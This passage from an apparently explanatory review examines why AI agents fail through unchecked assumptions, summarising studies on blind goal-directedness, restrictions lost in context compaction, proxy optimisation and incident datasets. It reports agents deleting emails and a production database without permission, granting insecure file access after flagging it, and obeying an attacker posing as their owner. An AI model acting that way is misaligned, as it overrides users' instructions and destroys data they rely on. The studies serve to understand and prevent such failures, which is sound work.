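| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5 | 44.9 | 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 49.4 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9 | 37.8 |

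These rates do not measure how often an agent misjudges an ordinary request, because the researchers used leading models to make the scenarios harder and kept only those that at least one such model failed and at least one passed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

To find out why agents failed, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an agent met some but not all of the criteria, focusing on cases where it could have discovered the missing information. In one scenario, a user wants captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on captions on the iPhone, although the lecture was playing through an Apple TV with its own caption settings. Gemini 3 Flash avoided this mistake by first calling the tool that shows where the sound is going. Agents made this kind of mistake in 73% of the scenarios that involved sending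 sound to another device. In a task to archive old documents, 68% of agents did not read the status field that marked some files as awaiting legal review.

Because the researchers selected these runs, the percentages cannot be combined to estimate how often agents generally leave information unchecked. One more tool call would often have supplied the missing fact, so the failures did not always come from a lack of access. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. Of the six models Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested this way, Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, 1.5 percentage points, and GPT-5 lost 3.4.

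### Acting on a guess

In the phone scenarios, the request seems clear and the difficulty comes from the surroundings. Other requests are themselves ambiguous or make no sense. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested how agents that operate a desktop computer respond to such requests. They use *blind goal-directedness* to mean a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in the circumstances.

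They wrote 90 tasks, 30 of each of three types. In the first type, the instruction is harmless on its own but the context makes it harmful, as when a file the agent has to post online contains a threat. Tasks of the second type leave out a detail or are ambiguous. One asks the agent to run the script that tidies up a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without opening it, and the script deleted all the files. Tasks of the third type are contradictory or impossible, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk.

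A language model judged whether each agent intended to do the undesired thing and whether it succeeded. Its verdicts matched human reviewers' 93.75% of the time in a sample of 48 runs. Averaged over nine models, agents showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of tasks and carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. For the ambiguous tasks alone, the figures were 74.0% and 42.6%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest overall rate of blind goal-directedness, at 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 95.5%. Two small models rarely completed the undesired actions, but the researchers attribute this to lack of skill, because both intended them in more than 84% of tasks.

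These rates are high partly because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. The researchers also did not report how often the agent failed to check information that was available. An agent can open both scripts before running one, for example, but in other tasks it made up an email address or an amount of money that the user had not given.

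Telling agents to pause before each step and consider the context greatly reduced blind goal-directedness in some models. The rate fell from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. These models could therefore recognise many of the problems but did not look for them by default.

Agents sometimes recognised a problem but did not change what they did. In one task, the user wrongly assumes that giving everyone permission to read and change confidential files will protect them. An agent based on o4-mini, which the researchers had told to consider safety, wrote that this was insecure and that access for the owner alone would be safer, but it then gave everyone access.

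### Where long tasks break

An unchecked assumption can do more damage in a long task, because later steps build on it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how failures change as tasks get longer in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They used web browsing, operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated two-armed robot. For the first two, they began with tasks that GPT-5-mini always solved in a baseline run, then inserted extra steps or joined several tasks together. The text names the models as GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, but some captions label the same results with the names of older models.

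The agents succeeded in 36.3% of 3,132 runs. In the robot tasks, the GPT-5 agent's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% as length increased. If each increase had added one equally hard and independent task, the last three figures would have been about 86%, 79% and 74%. The robot agent had to write its whole plan before the arms moved, so it could not look again after each step. Each step in the plan therefore assumed that the earlier ones would work.

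A language model then sorted the 1,995 failures by cause. Planning errors, such as leaving out a step or doing things in the wrong order, were the most common cause for both models, at 64.9% of failures for GPT-5-mini and 46.5% for Claude-4-Sonnet. GPT-5-mini lost track of earlier information in 18.3% of its failures, compared with 2.2% for Claude-4-Sonnet. A larger share of Claude-4-Sonnet's failures, 32.5%, came from changes in its environment that it did not expect or notice.

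False assumptions and forgotten instructions together made up less than 5% of each model's failures. The paper calls forgetting one of the dominant problems of long tasks, but these counts do not support that. The share of false assumptions is small partly because the category is narrow. When an agent ignores an error message and carries on as if its command had worked, the paper counts this as an environment failure, although the agent has also made a false assumption. Two human experts agreed only moderately when they sorted 40 of the failures, which suggests that the categories are hard to tell apart.

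Wang, Bai and colleagues give an example of an agent failing to check a fact it could have checked. The agent has to work with the files in a folder and saves a list of them to a text file, so nothing appears on the screen. It takes the empty screen to mean that the folder is empty and answers "0", when it could have opened the list it had just made. They do not measure how often agents make this kind of mistake.

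Wang, Bai and colleagues also describe incidents from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of agents running on a system called OpenClaw. By their account, one agent refused to "share" emails containing sensitive data but agreed to "forward" them. Another assumed, without checking, that a message in its owner's name came from the owner, and carried out privileged commands for an attacker who had posed as the owner in a new channel.

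### Tools that depend on one another

Designers of language-model agents also make assumptions about the tools they provide. *Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* identifies three common ones: tools work independently, actions can be undone, and errors show up where they occur. It adds that designers assume the environment gives the agent enough feedback to tell whether an action was correct, and that the agent can judge its own success from signs such as consistent reasoning. These assumptions make agents easier to train, because an agent that can see and undo its mistakes can learn from them.

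The paper uses flood measurement to show how they can fail. An agent receives satellite images from before and after a flood and has to calculate how much land is under water. It should choose images that match the dates of the flood, convert them to the same map coordinates, align them on the same grid, and calculate the area using the cell size in the image's metadata. In the paper's illustration, a general-purpose agent gets the dates, the order of the steps, the coordinates and the units wrong, yet returns a plausible number.

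A wrong assumption about cell size may go unnoticed. Suppose the agent counts 50,000 flooded cells that are each 10 metres wide, so the flood covers 5 square kilometres. If the agent assumes the cells are 30 metres wide, it reports 45 square kilometres. The multiplication is correct and no tool returns an error, so somebody can find the mistake only by comparing the result with another source.

Some steps also destroy information. If the agent merges the 10-metre cells into 30-metre ones and discards the originals, it cannot recover the finer detail. The flood case is hypothetical, but the same assumptions can fail on an ordinary computer. An agent that deletes a file without a backup or sends an email cannot undo the action.

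### Summaries that lose a restriction

An agent can also lose a fact that was once in its context. Every language model has a *context window*, a limit on how much text it can receive at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Long tasks exceed this limit, so scaffolds use *compaction*: when the context is nearly full, a model summarises the work so far and the agent continues from the summary. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, this happens when

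$$\ell(H^t) \ge \alpha L_{\max}$$

Here $H^t$ is the history of the session up to turn $t$, $\ell(H^t)$ is its length in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the context window and $\alpha$ is a fraction the designers choose, typically 0.90 to 0.95. The scaffold then replaces $H^t$ with the summary $C(H^t)$.

Compaction works like the state abstraction $\phi$ that merges situations for the crossing robot. If two histories produce the same summary, the agent can no longer tell them apart. Suppose one user asks the agent to tidy an inbox, and another asks for the same but forbids deleting anything without permission. If both requests are summarized as "tidy the inbox", the agent will treat the two users alike.

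Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this after reports that an agent had deleted a user's emails. They asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold summarised it. The agent then received a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The researchers ran 100 sessions:

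| | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|
| Before the summary | 0 of 100 |
| After the summary | 30 of 100 |
| After the summary, with the restriction repeated | 13 of 100 |

Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the restriction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37%) and in two of the 25 that kept it (8%), so losing the restriction made deletions much more likely. When the user repeated the restriction right after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

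According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, summarisers prioritise what the agent needs to continue, such as its goal, progress and next steps. A restriction is easy to lose because the task makes sense without it. Some scaffolds do ask for restrictions, including Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces its summarising prompt, which requests "constraints, or user preferences". Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that a prompt aimed specifically at restrictions helped, but still preserved fewer than 40% of them in long chats.

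In a larger test, 15 different restrictions were inserted into long sessions, which were then summarised with several methods. On average, 17% of the restrictions survived. Survival depended heavily on session length. In one set, about 90% survived in sessions of 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as sessions grew to 100,000.

The researchers built many of the long sessions by joining unrelated ones, which weakens the test. Their chat sessions combined about 128 conversations on average, and a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first as out of date. But restrictions also disappeared from sessions that had not been joined. When gpt-oss-120b summarised its own long research sessions, 8.4% of the restrictions survived. No method preserved more than 28.6% of the restrictions that people had written in real software projects.

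Newer models lose restrictions too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In one test, an agent had to write a program that behaved like an existing one without copying the original, using the internet or submitting work derived from the original. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

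A developer who watched only the agents' scores might miss this loss and conclude that compaction was harmless. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of a million tokens, the scores hardly changed when the researchers forced earlier and more frequent summaries. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its own files to see what it has built, but the rules exist only in its context. The rule test covered just two programs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but records of real users' coding sessions show a similar pattern. Summaries in those sessions were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work and what to leave alone as to drop descriptions of what to build.

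One remedy, used by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, is to extract restrictions from the conversation in a separate step and attach them to the finished summary. More than 90% of the restrictions then survived, and the model followed them in 93.4% to 96.3% of cases. The method works only if the extraction step recognises a restriction and the agent obeys it.

### Guessing, checking and asking

An agent must make some assumptions to be useful. Even the request to share AirPods leaves open how loud the podcast should be, whether the colleague has agreed and what to do if somebody calls. Connecting the earbuds by hand would be quicker than answering all these questions. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not let agents ask questions in their test, because many assistants work in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome. They regard knowing when to ask as a separate skill, which the test does not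 measure.

An agent can often check a fact without asking anyone. As with the threshold for asking a person, a reliable check is worthwhile if its burden is smaller than the expected loss from a mistake. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an old document is under legal review, and archiving it by mistake would cause a loss of 1000. The expected loss is 20. If, on the same scale, reading the file's status has a burden of 1 and interrupting the user has a burden of 50, then reading the status is worthwhile but interrupting the user is not. The rule helps only if the agent has thought of legal review.

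Stronger models seem to account for more such factors. GPT-5.2-pro passed nearly ten times as many of the phone scenarios as the small Gemma model, and models released since then may do better. But GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios and its successor, GPT-5.1, only 20.5%, a gap well beyond the margin of error of about 6 or 7 points on each figure. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that what a model's training emphasizes may matter more than its general ability. A company that switches its agent to a newer model therefore cannot assume that the new model will account for everything the old one did.

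## Why failures gather on factors left out of the model

The crossing robot fails in fog because its state leaves out visibility, and the phone agents failed because they had not read some settings. These cases suggest that once an agent is in use, its failures come mainly from factors its designers left out. Examples cannot establish this, because anyone who looks for such failures will find some. Supporting the claim requires reasons to expect the pattern, and counts of causes across failures that were not chosen to illustrate it.

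There are at least four reasons to expect failures to cluster around factors left out of the model. Testing removes the hazards it covers, optimisation can use up whatever the objective omits, every design rests on many assumptions, and tests often omit the same factors as the design. Counts of failures support the claim less clearly.

### What testing leaves behind

Suppose the designers' model covers 80% of an agent's initial risk. Testing removes 95% of that part and does nothing about the rest. If the initial risk is 100 units, 4 of the 80 modelled units remain, along with all 20 unmodelled ones. With $m$ for the modelled share of the initial risk and $r$ for the fraction of it that testing removes, the unmodelled share of the remaining risk is

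$$\frac{1-m}{(1-m)+m(1-r)} = \frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times 0.05} \approx 0.83$$

Unmodelled factors are as dangerous as before, but they now account for 83% of the risk instead of 20% because total risk has fallen by 76%. So if an operator finds that unmodelled factors caused five in six failures, the reason may be very good testing.

The share depends on what testing achieves:

| Modelled risk removed | Unmodelled risk removed | Risk left (of 100) | Unmodelled share |
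|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 60 | 33% |
| 95% | 0% | 24 | 83% |
| 95% | 50% | 14 | 71% |
| 95% | 95% | 5 | 20% |

With this 80/20 split, if testing reduces only the modelled risk, it must remove more than 75% of that risk before unmodelled factors become the larger part. Real tests usually reduce some of the unmodelled risk too. A robot that practises on real streets will meet rain whether or not anyone modelled rain, and its designers can then do something about it.

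### How optimisation uses up what the objective omits

Testing leaves a neglected factor as it was, but optimisation can make it worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a robot whose objective covers only some of the things people care about. They describe the world by $L$ numbers called attributes, and a higher value of any attribute is better. The model has four parts:

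- $U(s)$ is people's utility in state $s$. It rises with every attribute.
- $C(s) \le 0$ is a constraint that limits which states are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so the attributes share a limited resource. Once the robot reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- The proxy is the objective that the robot actually receives. It covers fewer than $L$ attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to push the proxy as high as the constraint allows.
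- $b_k$ is the lowest value that attribute $k$ can take.

An invented example with two attributes shows what can happen. A delivery robot affects speed, $a$, and the comfort of pedestrians, $b$. Both start at 0, and the constraint is $a + b \le 0$, so each extra unit of speed costs a unit of comfort. People's utility is

$$U(a,b) = -\left(16\times 2^{-a} + 2^{-b}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the loss from slow deliveries, and the second is the loss from discomfort. Adding one unit of an attribute halves the loss from that attribute, and removing one doubles it. The designers gave the robot a proxy that includes only the loss from slow deliveries.

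| Speed | Comfort | Loss from slow deliveries | Loss from discomfort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| 1 | −1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | −3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | −4 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 6 | −6 | 0.25 | 64 | 64.25 |
| 10 | −10 | 0.02 | 1,024 | 1,024.02 |

The first two units of speed make people better off. By the fourth, that gain is gone, but the robot keeps speeding up because its score is still improving. A trial that ended at two units would have looked like a success.

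Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when every incomplete proxy leads to this outcome. Their theorem concerns the set of states that are possible and give people a utility of at least $u$:

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

Suppose this set is compact for every $u$, meaning that it is closed and bounded, so no attribute can go to infinity in either direction within the set. Then, for any level $u$, any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it covers, and any omitted attribute $k$, there is a threshold $B$. If $b_k$ is below $B$, fully optimising the proxy eventually lowers people's utility to $u$ or below. If the set is not compact for some $u$, not every incomplete proxy has this effect.

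The delivery robot meets the compactness condition. Changing the example shows how much depends on the theorem's conditions:

- **A higher floor.** If comfort cannot fall below −3, the robot has to stop at a speed of 3. The total loss is then 10, which is worse than the best possible 8 but still better than the initial 17.
- **Constant returns.** Let utility be $2a + b$ instead. Each trade now gains two units of utility and costs one, however far the robot goes. The set is no longer bounded, and the incomplete objective never does harm.
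- **No effect on omitted attributes.** If the robot has to keep comfort constant, any increase in its proxy is a real gain. But in this example it could not raise speed at all, because only comfort can pay for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also regard it as difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.
- **Regular correction.** People can replace the proxy at intervals. It should then cover the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of the shared resource. In the example that attribute is speed until it reaches 2, where speed and comfort are equally valuable. A person who checks after every unit can stop the robot there, but one who checks after every four units first looks when the gain has already gone.

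The guarantee for regular correction assumes that the robot lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. Without that assumption, the best guaranteed result comes from switching the robot off immediately. Correction also requires somebody to notice that pedestrians are uncomfortable, so it can help only with omitted attributes that people can still observe and judge.

The theorem describes what happens if optimisation continues without limit, but real agents stop long before that. It gives the direction of change, not the rate of failure. Experiments suggest that the direction matters in practice. A 2022 paper by Pan and colleagues, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), found that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones.

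### Negative side effects

The lost comfort is a *negative side effect*, the term Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) use in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* for an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended ones. They classify these effects by seven properties.

| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car splashes pedestrians, or misses a construction worker's hand signals |
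| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | A robot marks a wall, or breaks a vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | One road has puddles, or every road to the destination does |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot dirties rugs by pushing a box over them, in a home with many rugs or few |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | A slipping robot scratches the wall 20% of the time |
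| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot's sensors detect the scratch, or do not |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A car stops for a bird that will not move, or splashes someone and drives on |

Several of these properties apply to the delivery robot. Its side effect does not prevent deliveries, so a test that measures only deliveries would show steady improvement. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that designers typically find such effects hard to identify in advance. Reversibility determines how much a late correction can achieve. If pedestrians have stopped using the street for good, a new objective will not bring them back. Observability alone does not let an agent avoid a side effect, because the agent can detect a scratch on a wall without any information that people dislike scratches.

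Some negative side effects occur even though the objective is right. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars were right to avoid hitting the birds, but their model left out the fact that edging forward would startle the birds into moving, which developers later added. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues say this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. The vacuum cleaner had the same objective and took the same action as elsewhere, but its designers had not planned for people sleeping on the floor. Omissions in a model's knowledge or data can therefore cause the same kind of harm as omissions in its objective, though the paper does not estimate how often either happens.

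### Many assumptions that seldom fail

A design can rest on assumptions that are each very reliable and still break one of them fairly often. If 100 independent assumptions each hold in 99.9% of runs, the chance that at least one fails in a given run is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. To bring this down to 0.1%, the designers would have to make each assumption fail only about once in 100,000 runs. A broken assumption need not cause a failure, however. If one break in ten does so, about 1% of runs fail.

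In practice, assumptions are rarely independent. A single storm can blind a sensor, flood a road and keep the support staff busy. Suppose there are 100 assumptions and each fails in 0.1% of runs. If they always failed together, all 100 would fail in 0.1% of runs and none would fail in the rest. If no two ever failed in the same run, 10% of runs would have a failed assumption. If they formed ten independent groups of ten, and the assumptions in each group always failed together, about 1% of runs would have failed assumptions, and nearly all of those runs would have exactly ten.

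The average number of broken assumptions is 0.1 per run in every case. When the breaks are correlated, they occur in fewer runs but with more in each, and a fallback designed for one problem at a time may not handle them. Assumptions can also fail together across a fleet, as when many Waymo cars needed help at once during the San Francisco power outage.

This arithmetic applies equally to stated and unstated assumptions, so it explains why some assumption often fails but not why it should be an unstated one. If designers had stated 80 of the 100 assumptions and all were equally reliable, 80% of the breaks would affect stated assumptions. The unstated share grows if designers improve only the stated assumptions. Suppose they make the 80 stated assumptions each hold in 99.99% of runs and leave the other 20 at 99.9%. In 10,000 runs, there would be about 80 breaks of stated assumptions and 200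 of unstated ones, so unstated assumptions would account for 71% of the breaks.

### Tests that share the design's omissions

Engineers often write tests from the same requirements that guided the design, so when a requirement is missing, the test that would have revealed the gap is missing too. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* describes F-22 fighters whose computers crashed in 2007 as the planes crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether anyone should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether a test under realistic flight conditions would have been a better way to find the error. A team that checked only the written requirements could have passed every test without simulating a crossing.

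Using independent programmers does not fully solve this problem. Prokop cites a 1990 experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, in which several programs written from one specification failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If two programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of inputs. But if half of each program's failures come from the same case missing from the specification, both fail on slightly more than 0.5%, over fifty times as often. Prokop therefore recommends starting from different requirements and keeping the work independent through testing.

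### Evidence from spacecraft software

In 1993, the software engineer Robyn Lutz examined safety-related errors in the software of two space probes, Voyager and Galileo. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of her study, reports 87 such errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to a weakness in the development process. Errors in how the software worked with other components came mostly from poor communication between teams. The other faults came mainly from failures to recognise or understand requirements, and missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors in this group.

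Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to start with inadequate requirements, while other errors more often start in the design phase. This supports the claim that omissions matter, especially for safety. But engineers found all these errors during integration and system testing, before launch. Testing can evidently reveal many missing requirements, so tests do not always leave out the same factors as the design.

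A later study looked at what remained after launch. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, analysed 189 reports of critical anomalies on seven spacecraft. In 145 cases, engineers changed something other than the flight software, such as a procedure or the software on the ground. The other 44 led to these outcomes:

| Outcome for the flight software | Reports |
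|---|---|
| Code changed, with no change to design or requirements | 15 |
| New requirement | 11 |
| Design changed | 9 |
| Earlier software patch corrected | 2 |
| Existing emergency command sent | 1 |
| Fix not carried out | 1 |
| Unclassified | 5 |

Seven of the 11 new requirements dealt with rare events, such as an unexpected cloud of debris that stopped a spacecraft from determining its position. The other four compensated for hardware problems, including a damaged solar panel. None of the 11 corrected an existing requirement. Lutz and Mikulski infer that testing had been effective at removing faulty requirements, which fits the calculation in which testing leaves mainly unmodelled hazards.

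However, new requirements account for only a quarter of the 44 reports. Engineers dealt with 24 of the reports by changing code or design without changing the requirements. Missing requirements were therefore typical of requirements problems after launch, but not of software problems overall. Lutz and Mikulski also found it hard to see how the development process could have prevented these omissions, because they concerned subtle, rare or unexpected circumstances.

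Prokop's dataset covers 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, 90% of them in aerospace. Her team judged that additional code could have averted the problem in 22 incidents (40%). In nine incidents (16%), all among those 22, they also judged that the project could not reasonably have known about the problem in advance. The dataset therefore gives fair support to the view that software often lacks something it needs, but much weaker support to the view that nobody could have anticipated what was missing.

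### Evidence from agents that use language models

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 253 reports of incidents in which a language-model agent caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. The sample also includes demonstrations on shipped products and companies' own evaluations. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 (86%) involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard.

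In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database behind a customer's live product, even though the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. According to the report, the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated the situation offline as a repository whose tests use the production database, and asked current models to fix a bug. The models erased live data in about half of the sessions. In a matched control where the tests used a temporary database, all 15 sessions left the live data intact.

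The researchers built 108 such replications from 96 incidents. In 89% of the replications, at least one session reproduced the reported harm. Agents based on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of the controls. The researchers accepted a control only if even a reckless agent could not cause the harm there, which makes the low rate in the controls less informative. The rates of 18% to 33% show that the hazards can still mislead current models, and also that the models avoided the harm in most sessions.

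In a further experiment, Wang, Alam and colleagues added a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database. Harm fell for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%. Most of the harm remained when the note stated the relevant fact but not its consequence. So missing information only partly explains the mistakes, because an agent can receive the fact and still fail to act on what it implies.

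People could have considered these hazards. For example, a developer who sets up a test suite can find out which database it uses. The incidents support the claim that agents often fail because of something missing from their context, but they do not show that the omission was unavoidable.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,184 failed coding runs by 21 combinations of model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Most of the decisive errors were epistemic, meaning they concerned the agent's knowledge or its use of information. Half of the failed runs contained their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but half showed no outward sign of trouble until about step 16. Epistemic errors include both missing knowledge and misread evidence, so their number does not show how many failures came from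 factors absent from the agent's context.

### Failures over things the designers had considered

Other evidence counts against the claim that failures gather on factors left out of the model. Yuan and colleagues (2014) traced most catastrophic failures in distributed systems to mishandled errors that the software had already signalled. Somebody had foreseen these errors, since the software could report them. In automated driving, *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) attributes most human takeovers to technical limits in recognising the surroundings and making decisions under uncertainty, two problems that designers of such cars work on all the time.

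The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 involved a false assumption that engineers had discussed. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. The system's software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

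The failure began when the software tried to convert a number called the horizontal bias into an integer. The number was too large to convert because Ariane 5 builds up much more horizontal speed early in its flight than Ariane 4 did. The resulting error shut down the computer. The backup computer was identical and ran the same software, so it failed in the same way at almost the same time.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables that could cause it. They protected four but left the horizontal bias and two others unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that all three either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to the decision, but the Board found no justification for it in the source code, and the volume of documentation hid the assumption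 from outside reviewers.

Several other assumptions turned this error into the loss of the rocket:

- The partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference system. No test then checked how the system would behave on that trajectory, although the Board concluded that a feasible ground test would have exposed the problem.
- The specification required the computer to shut down after any software error. This made sense for random hardware faults, which a healthy backup can cover, but not for a design error present in both units.
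- The calculation that failed was useful only before lift-off. On Ariane 4, it continued for a while into the flight so that the crew on the ground could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 had no such need, but the project kept the feature because it had worked well before.
- In 1992, the project decided to leave the real inertial reference systems out of the full flight simulations and use software models of them instead.

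The range assumption is evidence that failures can come from factors people had considered. The missing trajectory is a clear example of tests that leave out the same factor as the design. The partners knew the trajectory but decided to leave it out of one component's requirements, and the engineers who tested that component worked from those requirements.

### How hindsight and coding rules affect the counts

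Ariane 5 had several causes, so how it is counted depends on the rules for classifying incidents. Prokop classifies it as a traditional programming error and answers "no" to both of her questions, one about missing code and the other about something the project could not have known. But the Board named the unprotected conversion as a primary technical cause, and protecting it would have meant adding code, as the engineers did for four other variables. Someone else classifying the failure could reasonably have answered "yes" to the question about missing code. The Tempe crash is just as hard to classify. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, while *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) treats the crash as a breakdown between perception and action, made worse by weak oversight.

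The number of causes that coders may assign also affects how often missing factors are counted. Wang, Alam and colleagues choose the cause closest to the agent's decision, whereas *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) assigns every type of failure that the reports support. Suppose that, of 100 incidents, 60 involve a missing factor, 70 involve a badly handled error, and 30 involve both. Missing factors are counted in 60% of incidents if coders list every cause, but in 30% if they choose only the cause nearest to the harm and this is always the badly handled error when both are present.

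A broad definition can produce a very high count. de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, attribute 83% of workplace AI incidents to systems with traits that workers did not want, such as being imaginative instead of practical. A language model read news reports and judged whether the system had shown the unwanted trait and whether the incident would still have happened with the opposite one. The researchers compared 12 pairs of traits, so an incident had many chances to qualify. If coders wrongly accepted each pair only 14% of the time, independently of the others, 84% of incidents would still qualify by accident:

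$$1 - 0.86^{12} \approx 0.84$$

This is an illustration, not an estimate of the study's error rate. The 83% also covers only the 214 incidents that the researchers could match to a work task. The 179 that qualified are 63% of all 286 workplace incidents they identified.

Coders can also disagree about causes, or agree because they rely on the same report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, found only moderate agreement on types of failure and treats the findings that depend on them as provisional. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two coders agreed on all 20 incidents in a sample. They attributed a Waymo car's lighting error to gaps in the evaluation data because the report on it had named that cause. Their agreement shows that they applied the categories in the same way, but the report could still be wrong about the cause.

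Many reports are unreliable or thin. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI incident databases draw heavily on news articles. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked their 253 records against the most detailed sources they could find and corrected 76, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name. Another two conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. Filters can also remove whole classes of causes. Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or did not finish, mainly because of infrastructure problems, so readers can learn little about such failures from their count.

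Hindsight makes omissions look more decisive than they were. After a failure, investigators know which factor mattered and can nearly always name a check that would have caught it. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) applied 159 assessment questions to a 2023 accident in San Francisco involving a robotaxi operated by Cruise. Public records were enough to answer only 51, and 50 of those answers identified a shortcoming. Nobody can tell whether 50 is unusually high without the same assessment of a robotaxi operator that had no accident.

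The same problem affects counts of unmodelled factors. If investigators find such a factor in 90% of failed runs but would also find one in 90% of successful runs, the count gives no reason to think that these factors make failure more likely. Studies that examine only failures cannot make this comparison.

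## Finding assumptions before deployment

Unlike accident investigators, designers have to look for faulty assumptions before there is a failure to start from. It is easiest to start with the assumptions that somebody has already stated. In published research, at least, people state some kinds of assumptions far more often than others.

### Which assumptions researchers state

Besides the formula linking a proof to a deployed machine, the survey by Li and colleagues contains a count of stated assumptions. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 dealt with verification, 36 with control and 25 with keeping systems safe while they run. In each paper they marked the guarantees, the assumptions behind them and any statement of what happens if an assumption fails. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" as well as the word "assume". This gave them 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.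 They then gave every assumption one or more of 14 tags, 637 in all, and sorted the tags into four categories:

| Category | What it covers | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the model simplifies the system and how accurate it is, including any neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, people, faults, and fixed tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Laws of motion, limits of motors and brakes, starting conditions, timing | 18.7% |
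| Sensing and perception | Sensor noise and delay, reliability of learned detectors | 8.5% |

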